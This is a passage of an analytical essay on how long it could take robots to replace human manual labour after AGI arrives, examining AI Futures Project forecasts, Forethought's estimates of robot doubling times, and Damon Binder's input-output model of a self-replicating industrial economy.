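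In 2026 their forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group made its dates slightly earlier again. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, made the largest change. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. Previously, the forecaster with the earliest date had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

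These revisions all change when the gap is expected to start, but they don't cover how long robots will take after that. The November update is therefore not a forecast that robots will replace manual workers by 2029 or 2030.

The revisions could still affect the length of the gap indirectly. If AGI arrives two years earlier, there will be fewer robots, fewer robot factories and less data from robots at work. At the recent pace of doubling every six months, annual production of humanoids would be a sixteenth of what it would have been two years later. AGI would then have to do more of the work of expanding robotics itself, which would probably lengthen the gap somewhat.

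The AI Futures Project's second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), has more to do with the length of the lag. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and negotiate what a footnote calls "severe limits on AI progress and robot production". Even with these limits, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months.

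Kokotajlo gave more detail in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. The plan caps growth at one doubling a year, and only about 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, compared with roughly 60 percent now. Some people may have stopped working because they can live on the government's "Citizen's Dividend". But an economy could hardly grow that fast with so few workers unless machines did most of the physical work. So in the plan, robots take over most manual jobs several years before superintelligence, with help from AI much weaker than the AI that designs the robots in AI 2027.

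This part of the plan is thinly supported. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader who admires the plan regrets that its forecasts of robotics automation aren't explained in more detail. The cap is still interesting because it would let governments choose how long the gap lasts. If robot production in AI 2027 were limited to one doubling a year, the billionth robot would arrive in late 2034 at the earliest, even if factories could make it by mid-2032.

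## Forethought: robots that build robots

How soon there could be enough robots for most manual work depends on how quickly their number can double, which the AI 2027 team called hard to predict. In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought tried to estimate this rate in what they call a rough research note. They use the term *industrial explosion* for physical growth that accelerates because robots and factories build more robots and factories. They estimate that the number of robots would take about a year to double at first and might eventually double in days or weeks.

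People discussed the idea before it had this name. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Shulman considers objections about how quickly an economy run by AI could double.

### Later and slower than AI

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, partly because data on physical work is scarce. Forethought adds that AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. AI could therefore start improving itself before it had mastered much else, whereas an industry that copies itself needs machines for everything from mining to wiring.

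They also expect physical growth to be slower once it starts. The computation a dollar buys on an AI chip doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that the equivalent doubling for robots takes one to four years. They base this on Goldman Sachs, which forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20 percent a year and later estimated that they were falling by 40 percent. Both figures are far above the 3 percent a year used in Anthropic's 40-year calculation. At that rate, the price of a robot would take 23 years to halve. The figures may describe different kinds of robot, but a guess of one to four years is clearly on the optimistic side.

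Another reason is that each round of improvement takes longer, because companies can train an AI system in months but need more time to build a complex factory.

### The three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, as in AI 2027. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers, and factories can copy themselves without human help. In the third, which Forethought calls nanotechnology, atomic-scale machines build almost anything that physics allows. Small things are faster to build, partly because they have more surface for their size and can take in material faster. Bacteria multiply faster than large animals for the same reason.

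The stages would blend into each other. Many of the early robots would probably be humanoids, because most equipment is designed for human bodies, though later designs could drop the human shape. People might keep running the old machines while factories made new ones for robots.

The gap would end during the second stage, unless nanotechnology arrived very early. Some commenters on the note expect it to, because they think a superintelligent AI might need only one laboratory and a few days to invent it, in which case estimates about factories would hardly matter. Davidson and Hadshar accept that early nanotechnology would speed things up. But to invent it in days, AI would have to manage with almost no slow physical experiments, which is even harder to believe than AI 2027's three months for designing a dexterous robot.

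### A tenfold gain without robots

AI-directed human labour needs no progress in robotics. Besides instructing individual workers, AI could redesign the way a factory works or coordinate thousands of people on one project. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three numbers:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | AI brings average workers up to the level of the best |
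| Better-run firms | 3 times | AI brings average firms up to the level of the best |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers take up manual work |

2 × 3 × 2 = 12

Davidson and Hadshar round this to ten, and Forethought's summary of the note suggests that it could happen within a few years.

The first number comes from studies of how much output differs between workers in similar jobs. In a set of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produced about 1.2 times the average output. At three standard deviations, that would be 1.6 times the average, and another study implies 1.9. For firms, Forethought uses two standard deviations, which gives between 1.7 and 3.7 times the average. Three would be too high because some firms are more productive thanks to better equipment, which AI can't replace as quickly as it can improve planning.

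One critic objected that these calculations assume worker productivity is normally distributed, and that AI could raise output by much more if a few workers are many times better than everyone else. The reply was that studies mostly find normal distributions, except in elite knowledge work, though the studies may miss things such as a worker's effect on team morale.

The third number is the weakest. Another commenter pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost office jobs would rather live on benefits. If a country had three manual workers for every office worker, moving every office worker into manual work would raise output by at most a third, making the total gain eightfold. With no new manual workers, the gain would be sixfold. Even the sixfold figure may count some of the gain twice, since some firms are productive because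 they employ the best workers.

A sixfold gain would still be enormous, and it would come while robots couldn't do most of the work. Manual workers might earn more, or office workers competing for their jobs might keep wages down. Whether manual workers gained any bargaining power would depend partly on how long this stage lasted. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that workers might lose some freedom as productivity rises, which seems likely if an AI watches their every movement.

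### Estimating the first doubling

People can only work so fast, so AI-directed labour raises output only once. Any further growth has to come from robots. Forethought measures this growth by the *robot doubling time*, which is how long the number of robots and similar machines takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, but the machines themselves were no better than today's.

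The first estimate asks how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $500 million of value a year would take two years. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought divides the value of the capital by the value added each year:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The note gives both amounts in billions of dollars instead of trillions. Value added is $2.67 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), and capital is $5.46 trillion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints the bureau's data. The note's summary table also inverts the fraction, which would give a doubling time of about six months. Neither error affects the two-year result, because the main text uses the correct fraction and both amounts are wrong by the same factor.

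Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the doubling time for several factors. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens it slightly. The calculation also omits labour, which they put at very roughly half of the total cost. They expect robots to cost less than people, and factories to offset the remaining cost by running day and night. Finally, they suppose that superhuman AI managers would make factories two to four times as productive, which shortens the doubling time from two years to between six months and one year.

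The labour adjustment looks reasonable. Manufacturers paid $1.02 trillion in wages and salaries in 2022, excluding benefits, or 38 percent of value added, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* (2026). If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, $1.64 trillion would be left for new capital and the doubling time would be 3.3 years. Doubling the factories' working hours would cut it to 1.7 years. Some factories, such as steelworks and chemical plants, couldn't do this because they already run through the night.

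The two-year doubling time also leaves out two effects that roughly cancel. Two years is how long factories could take to pay for their own replacement. If new machines started work immediately, they would help build the next ones, and capital would double in about 17 months. But if each new factory took a year to build, the doubling time would be two years again.

So the data support a doubling time of two years, and the one-year figure depends on a guess about AI managers. The data also cover all manufacturing, including breakfast cereal and medicines, but leave out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. Damon Binder, a researcher interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, still gets a similar answer with a broader method. He uses tables of what industries buy from each other and finds roughly one doubling a year.

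### How soon a robot could pay for itself

The second estimate starts with a worker who earns $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot with human skills would do six times as much, because it could work three times as many hours and AI would make it twice as productive as an average worker. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, so Davidson and Hadshar use $100,000:

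$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

This is too fast, because the cost of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory. Suppose companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must double too, so the cost of each year's robots has to cover as many new factories as already exist. The factory part of a robot's cost then becomes ten times as high, or five times as high if the doubling time is two years.

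The result depends on how much of a robot's cost is for the factory. If that share is *f* and the doubling time is *T* years, the robot pays for itself and its share of new factories when, in thousands of dollars:

240*T* = 100(1 − *f*) + 100*f* × 10/*T*

The left side is the value of the robot's work. On the right are its ordinary costs and the higher cost of factories. Davidson and Hadshar don't solve this equation, but it follows from their rule:

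| Factory share of the robot's cost | Doubling time | Doubling time if AI halves all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 100% | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

This matches Forethought's own range of one to two years. The last column covers their final correction, which suggests that half the cost of making a robot might be human cognitive work that AI would do almost for free. They conclude that the number of robots would then double in about a year or less. They trust this estimate less than the first one, with good reason, because a robot's work is worth $240,000 only while labour is scarce, and prices would be very different in a world with a billion robots.

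The estimates also vary a little between the main text, which gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", and the appendix, which ends with "a few years" and notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. One year is therefore best read as the optimistic end of the range. A two-year doubling time doesn't depend on assuming brilliant AI managers, and companies have already achieved it with other products.

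### Experience curves

Later doublings would probably be faster, because companies get better at making a product as they make more of it. In this pattern, known as an experience curve, the cost of making one unit falls by roughly the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If robots cost half as much to make, the same resources can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

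There is little reliable data for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest suggests that one doubling of production halves their cost, but it doesn't provide its raw data. Forethought therefore looks at other industries:

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |
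| Whole economy | 3 |

From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

The figures for chips, farming and the whole economy are based on doublings of total research spending, while the others are based on doublings of production. One commenter thought the figure for chips looked odd, because each doubling in the number of chips made usually cuts their cost by 20 to 30 percent, so halving the cost should take two or three doublings. Using the whole-economy figure for robots assumes that total spending on robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar think this is roughly reasonable because twice as many robots would give twice as many chances to collect data and run experiments.

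Here is what a factor of three would mean for the production lag. Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At a constant rate of one doubling a year, that takes ten years. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, the next three six months each, the next three three months each, and the last about six and a half weeks:

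3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ + ⅛ ≈ 5.4 years

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Three | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| Five | 7.5 years | 15.0 years |
| Growth rate never changes | 10 years | 20 years |

So the gap could be short, middle or long even without any delay in capability or deployment. Starting with a two-year doubling time adds more than five years to the central case, so the result depends heavily on the doubtful factor for AI managers.

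Several commenters thought these estimates were too slow, because experience curves describe how human engineers learn, and a superintelligent AI might learn much more from each robot it built. One reply was that better research methods could either give a single large gain, after which progress would return to the usual curve, or arrive gradually, which would look like a steeper curve. In the central example, a single gain that made every doubling four times as fast would shorten the time from 5.4 years to 1.3. A curve steep enough to double the growth rate after every doubling would shorten it to two years.

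### Construction and raw materials

Growth can't keep accelerating like this forever. In the central example, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years.

Construction time is one likely limit on this growth. The tenth doubling takes less than seven weeks, but a new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Ambitious projects have taken less than a year; Forethought cites Tesla's Shanghai factory. If slow construction meant that no doubling could take less than a year, growth would never accelerate and reaching a billion robots would take ten years. With a six-month minimum, it would take 6.5 years. Removing the minimum would save only about one more year.

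Companies could avoid some of this delay at first by converting existing factories. By the time they needed new ones, better technology might have made those cheaper to build. How much they can convert depends on the supply of parts and factory space, which Epoch AI has studied.

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will be a serious limit. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. The human body is also evidence that a capable machine can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Binder also thinks scarce materials aren't a hard barrier.

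One commenter replied that a lack of good land did hold back growth for most of history. Another argued that if demand for energy and materials suddenly rose, their prices would rise steeply too. Past economies did have more time to adapt. Over ten years, demand that grows by 3 percent a year rises by about a third, while demand that doubles every year rises a thousandfold.

Still, a billion robots would not need much material by industrial standards. At 70 kilograms each, they would weigh 70 million tonnes, while the world makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. Shortages of bulk metals are therefore unlikely to prolong the gap, although shortages of specialised parts might. Common materials would be more of a constraint if growth continued far beyond a billion robots.

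Energy could slow growth sooner. A commenter pointed out that the growth of an industry powered only by solar panels is limited by how quickly its panels collect the energy needed to make more panels, which takes roughly a year with current technology. Others replied that no law of physics requires this to take so long, that some plants double in days on sunlight alone, and that fusion power might become available. These replies may be right about distant technology, but for the first few doublings it matters more that robot factories could also draw on existing power stations.

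### How fast doubling could become

To estimate how fast robots could multiply at most, Forethought compares them with living organisms. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and a week-old female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, which is nearly seven doublings. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling.

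These animals are evidence that fast copying is physically possible, but they don't make machine tools or take orders, and no factory works like a fly. They also don't set an upper limit on copying speed. One commenter asked why anyone should expect evolution to have found the fastest possible design, since nobody treats a cheetah's speed as the limit for a vehicle.

Davidson and Hadshar check the comparison by extending their experience curves to the most robots the Earth could support. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there would be enough energy for 100 trillion. That is about a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025. At the 100 trillion limit, the doubling time is a few days in Forethought's cautious calculation, a few hours in the middle one, and less than a second in the aggressive one.

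No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the curves clearly stop being realistic before doubling times get that short. These extreme speeds make little difference to the gap, because in the central example the first three doublings take more than half of the time needed to reach a billion robots.

### Robots that already have the skill

The most important assumption in both estimates is that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. In the second, Forethought even imagines robots that "drop from the sky" and can do every physical task a person can. Both estimates therefore start after the capability lag has ended. They give almost no information about when a robot will be able to wire a house, and someone who expects that to take 30 years can accept both.

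They also leave out most of the deployment lag. Davidson and Hadshar set aside human obstacles and note that people may choose not to automate everything. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, similarly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder answers part of this by arguing that competition makes restraint unstable. A country that limited its growth could fall behind a rival that didn't, and since physical output is a source of military power, governments would have a strong reason to allow robot factories, but less reason to speed up the use of robots in nursing homes.

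The gap is the time robots take to reach human skill after AGI plus the production lag. If robots reach human skill two years after AGI and there are a million of them by then, the central example gives a gap of 7.4 years. If they take ten years, the gap is 15.4 years, just long enough to count as long.

Companies might not wait for that skill before making robots in large numbers. One commenter compared robots with Tesla's cars, which are already built and could all drive themselves today if the software were good enough. Suppose companies make ten million robot bodies during the ten-year wait, and the experience reduces costs as much as in the central example. They would have completed the slowest doublings early, so reaching a billion would take only 2.2 more years, making the gap about 12 years. This would require someone to buy ten million robots that can't yet do most manual work.

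## Damon Binder: which physical jobs must be automated

Forethought assumes in its estimates that robots can already do the work. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who researches biosecurity and advanced AI at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how much work those robots would need to do. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays, he calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did everything, and then goes through the jobs it would need. The list is shorter than one might expect, because an economy that only builds more factories and robots doesn't need workers such as waiters. Binder thinks fairly crude machines could do most of the remaining jobs.

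### Growth rates from input-output tables

Binder's data come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might show how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to the shorter version of Binder's argument in AI Frontiers.

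An invented economy with two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such tables. Metalworks make metal, machine shops make machines, and both use machines. Each machine in a metalworks produces 10 tonnes of metal a year. Each machine in a machine shop builds two new machines a year, and every new machine requires 10 tonnes of metal. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Put 100 machines in the metalworks and 50 in the machine shops. The metalworks produce 1,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the machine shops to build 100 machines. Fifteen of the old machines wear out, so the economy gains 85:

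(100 − 15) ÷ 150 ≈ 0.57 a year

If every new machine starts work immediately, the number of machines doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.2 years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The doubling time also depends on how the machines are divided among industries. With 75 in each, there would be enough metal for only 75 new machines a year, and doubling would take 1.7 years.

The example so far assumes that the machines run themselves. If each one needs an operator and the economy has only 150 people, the 85 extra machines will stand idle, and the machine shops might as well make consumer goods instead. Binder thinks this shortage of workers is why real economies grow so slowly. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace things that wear out, because there would be nobody to staff many more factories.

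If each machine has a robot operator, the economy can keep growing because it can make the robots itself. Building them takes extra resources, but if a robot wears out as fast as a machine and takes a tenth as much metal and machine time to build, the economy's doubling time rises only from 1.2 years to 1.4. If a robot took as much metal and machine time to build as a machine, the doubling time would be about three years.

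Binder does this for 398 American industries. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, what wears out and what growth requires:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* is the list of outputs and *g* is the growth rate. *A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses per dollar of output, *D* the equipment it must replace each year, and *K* the equipment it must own. Only one value of *g* lets every industry have positive output and grow at the same rate, and it is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain.

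### A doubling every year or so

Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, the year of the latest tables. A robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four workers. The first row of the table shows free labour in factories that run day and night except during maintenance, and each later row adds a complication to those above it.

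| Complication | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Industry has to build the robots and computer chips | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference to growth because robots are a small part of the economy's output. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is 1.4 percent of output and data centres are 0.5 percent, while construction is nearly 20 percent and machinery 17 percent. Binder overstates the point a little in AI Frontiers, where he writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change growth significantly. In his own results, such a rise lengthens the economy's doubling time from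 0.9 years to 1.5.

Binder considers a yearly doubling cautious because it assumes technology doesn't improve. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes companies can switch to better methods that already exist or once did, and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Companies could do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, which they need only because they employ people. They could also return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel, which becomes an advantage once robots are cheap.

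Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected to several of these assumptions. One thought that factories for advanced computer chips would be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long waits. He also admitted that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. The tables measure equipment in dollars, so they treat a scarce machine that only one company can make like any other machine at the same price.

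Another reader pointed out that the four hours of battery storage Binder had assumed for solar power would not keep the electricity on, and Binder agreed. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that switching from fossil fuels to today's solar panels would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about 7 months to 17, even without the wasteful offices.

This reader also raised a more basic objection about demand, asking "who is buying a car every other day?" as long as people are in control. Another reader answered that governments could want unlimited amounts of weapons. Binder again answers that competition discourages restraint. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be producing twice as much as the second after two years. This makes fast growth more likely if governments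 feel threatened by each other, but it doesn't show that they would choose it. Binder also accepts that the economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. His tables can't show whether it will, so he turns to the jobs themselves.

### The jobs a self-copying economy needs

In a later essay in the series, Binder works out which occupations the fastest-growing economy would need if people still did the work. He then uses O*NET, the American government's occupational database, to divide each occupation into tasks, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

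| Type of task | Share of labour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no body, or can disappear | 53% | Paperwork, coordination, collecting routine data |
| Operating machines | 6% | Driving a truck, working a crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading a gauge, measuring a part |
| Movement and hands | 33% | Fitting parts together, laying pipe, repairing a pump |

AGI can do the paperwork by definition. Binder thinks it could do most of the perception with fixed sensors, plus a few drones or four-legged robots to carry instruments. Operating machines requires sensors and controls in the cab instead of a driver, and some mines already use self-driving trucks. The remaining 33 percent requires a body that can move and handle things.

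Factory jobs make up half of this manual work, or roughly 17 percent of all labour. They should be the easiest to automate, because engineers can design the building so that parts always arrive in the same place. Outdoor work such as construction makes up another 32 percent of the manual work, and it requires machines that can handle mud, weather and sites that are never quite alike. The remaining 18 percent is maintenance and repair, which Binder expects to be the hardest to automate because breakdowns are seldom routine and often happen in cramped places.

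Binder's count of jobs that must be automated includes hardly any waiters, carers, babysitters, doctors or teachers, because steelworks and robot factories don't buy their services. Binder's gap ends when industry can run without people, so it is considerably shorter than a gap that lasts until machines can also do most service and care work.

The fuller gap might never close. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that people may keep doing much of today's work even after AGI, because it matters too little to growth for anyone to use computing power on it (Fortune, 2026). Those jobs might not pay well, since Restrepo concludes that wages would converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. By Binder's figures, renting enough computing power to replace one office worker would cost about $1,100 a year, though high demand for other uses would raise that price.

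Binder's narrow count may be the more useful one for political purposes. Workers who produce electricity, steel and ammunition have leverage that waiters lack, because governments can't survive long without those goods. They would lose that leverage at the end of Binder's gap, even if other physical jobs had not yet been automated.

### Whether AGI could run the machines

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. These machines were physically capable of skilled work, but each needed a human operator, so they were worth using only where that person couldn't safely or easily go. New operators become passable within hours and proficient within months. Binder expects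 AGI to learn at least as well, and it could then copy the skill to every other machine.

The largest AI models are too slow to adjust a grip many times a second, but robotics companies already get around this by using a large model to plan actions and a smaller, faster one to control the movements. A grasp takes only a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms can practise it an enormous number of times. Rare mistakes would matter less in a factory than in a home. Binder thinks a process that works 99.9 percent of the time is good enough if the AI detects and corrects the other 0.1 percent.

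The weak point in Binder's argument is his definition of AGI. He assumes that an AI can't do all remote work without mastering real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. If so, most of the problem of controlling robots will be solved when AGI arrives. But an engineer can design a gearbox slowly, checking each step, while catching one that slips requires reacting in real time. A model could presumably complete all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index perfectly without ever having operated a crane.

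Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do all programming, design and paperwork in 2029, can control robot arms well in 2033, and runs industry without people in 2037. Counting from 2029 gives a middle gap of eight years. By Binder's definition, AGI arrives only in 2033, which gives a short gap of four years. The gap is shorter only because his definition places part of the capability lag before the starting date.

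So far AI does seem to be learning office work first. The models that played a toy piano perfectly in Artificial Analysis' November test still couldn't load a dishwasher. Binder could reply that these models can't yet do all remote work either, which is true, and that by the time they can, they may be much better at loading dishwashers.

### Grippers instead of hands

Binder agrees that no robot hand is as good as a human hand, but he doesn't think production needs one that is. For example, he points out that people whose fingertips have been numbed are clumsy but can still lift a full glass without spilling it. He also notes that some amputees farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers that open and close with a cable and give the user almost no sense of touch.

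The rest of his evidence comes from robots under human control. Researchers collect training data by having people remotely operate robots, most of them with simple grippers, to do household and tabletop tasks. A remote operator has also used 1X's humanoid NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. These demonstrations show that the robots' bodies are capable of the tasks, but not that AI could control them well enough to do the same. Binder notes that the demonstrations include very little heavy work. He found no humanoids digging or using power tools, though he suspects this is because companies design them for homes.

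*In good hands* (2024), an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, makes the opposite case, that AI, data and control theory are not enough without hands suited to the task. Some everyday actions require a response within milliseconds, such as steadying a package that has begun to slip or stopping a knife just before it cuts into the table. Rodney Brooks, who thinks robots need a sense of touch, would agree.

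The two sides are partly talking about different work. *In good hands* covers everything people do with their hands in a day, while Binder needs robots to do only the tasks that go into making machines, and a factory can clamp a package so that it doesn't slip. The amputees are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a welder with a hook still has a human brain and can feel an object's weight and resistance through the rest of the arm. Their success shows that good control can make up for a poor hand, which helps Binder's case only if AGI's control is as good as a person's.

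Clumsiness alone would not be a serious problem. A robot that works at half human speed is like one that costs twice as much, and in Binder's model the doubling time is 1.5 years even if robots and chips cost ten times as much. The real cost would be higher if slow robots left expensive machines idle, such as a machine tool that can't run until a robot loads the next part. Those machines would take longer to pay for themselves, and machinery is a much larger share of the economy than robots are.

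Factories can often remove the need for hands, as when engineers attach a drill directly to a robot's arm. Automatic screwdriving stations can already detect a badly threaded screw from the resistance, and a robot can apply a line of sealant instead of a gasket that somebody would have to press into place. Technicians could remove a whole faulty module and repair it on a bench, as airlines and data centres often do. Builders could assemble entire power rooms in a factory and deliver them finished. Underwater equipment already has connectors designed for machines to join, and Binder suggests using similar ones on land.

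Redesign works best for things that nobody has built yet, and in the first years of a buildout nearly all equipment would be old. A new factory can have cable channels wide enough for a robot, but the old power station that supplies it still has fittings made for human fingers.

Binder has the least evidence for construction. He points out that it is coarse, heavy work which people already do largely with machines. He suggests that demolition robots with interchangeable tools might work on the ground, and that robotic arms might replace the worker's basket on a boom lift. But he says a rigorous answer would mean grading each task from "already demonstrated" to "truly hard", which he has not done. Outdoor work is about 11 percent of all the labour in his count, so a large part of his conclusion depends on his impression that these tasks are feasible. He may well be right about digging trenches,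 but it is less obvious that robots could tie steel bars together, join buried pipes or guide a hanging beam into place.

### The few percent that resist

Binder expects two kinds of work to be hard to automate. One is routing cables and other floppy things. Machines can cut, strip and splice the wires for a car's electrical system, but none can lay out the whole bundle from end to end, because wires move unpredictably and almost every version of the bundle is different. The other is work done by feel in places nobody can see into, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or turning a bolt inside a cabinet. Today's grippers have almost no sense of touch, so robots can't easily feel their way where cameras can't see. Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything now, it would fail at a few percent of tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly.

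Even a few percent sounds like enough to stop everything, since a factory with no wiring produces nothing. Binder's reply is that the people whom machines replace elsewhere can do the remaining tasks. Say that 3 percent of labour has to stay human. In a workforce of 100, three people do that work. If the other 97 join them, there can be 33 times as much of it:

100 ÷ 3 ≈ 33

Output per worker can therefore rise about 33-fold before a shortage of people limits it. That is roughly five doublings, so engineers would have about five years to automate the remaining tasks if output per worker doubled every year. In AI Frontiers, Binder uses a more cautious 5 percent, which allows a 20-fold increase.

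The calculation assumes that everybody moves. Many people couldn't or wouldn't become cable fitters, and the limit falls quickly if only some of them do:

| Labour that stays human | Possible increase if all displaced workers move | Possible increase if one in ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 1.4-fold |

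If 3 percent of tasks resist automation and one displaced worker in ten takes them up, output reaches its limit after two doublings instead of five. If the tasks Binder calls awkward also had to be done by people, raising the total to 20 percent, output would not even double. His argument therefore depends on guesses about how many tasks resist automation and how many people are willing to do them. One in ten looks pessimistic, because high wages would attract some people and AI could guide inexperienced workers through the job. But even with that guidance, someone repairing a high-voltage cabinet for the first time would be working by touch without any practice.

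In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and argue that they will restrain any growth explosion. They find that machines have improved much faster than workers, and that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. The tasks left to people then improve slowly. This is compatible with Binder's arithmetic, which also has a limit, at 33 times today's output per worker. After that, production could grow only as fast as people got better at routing cables, unless engineers automated that too. But growth on that scale would have changed politics long before the economy reached the limit.

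The people doing the last 3 percent of the work could stop production by going on strike. At first they would have little leverage, because for every 3 of them there would be 97 others employers could hire. Their leverage would grow as industry expanded and hired the spare workers. It would be greatest just before the spare workers ran out, when employers would also have the strongest reason to automate the job.

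### How much time robot designs would add

Binder calculates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, electricity generation, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, would double in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling is slower because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries, like the invented economy with too few metalworks. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year over a similar period. Since each robot replaces about four workers, 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people, about half the number of Americans with jobs. But in the economy that grows fastest, the robots would be building power stations and machine tools, and most of the jobs they could have taken would still exist.

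Binder thinks that not knowing which robots to build would add little to these years. Companies could put imperfect robots to work, let the AI operating them report what went wrong, and improve the design while the buildout continued, so the capability lag would overlap with the production lag. This is plausible for much of the economy, because power stations and steelworks are useful whatever the robots look like. But people would have to build these plants until the robots worked well, and Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers and factories to hire more people at first. If good robots took five years to design, the buildout could begin without them but would soon run short of labour.

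He is also too quick to dismiss the deployment lag. In AI Frontiers he calls a few years of adoption delay a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when predicting the date of an industrial explosion, but the gap starts when AGI arrives, so uncertainty about that date doesn't make the delay less important. Three years of delay would turn a four-year gap into a seven-year one, long enough for one or two elections.

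If AGI doesn't arrive until 2036, Binder expects that millions of robots will already be at work, the industry supplying them will be larger, and factories will need fewer people. Most of the slow first doubling might then be over before the gap begins.

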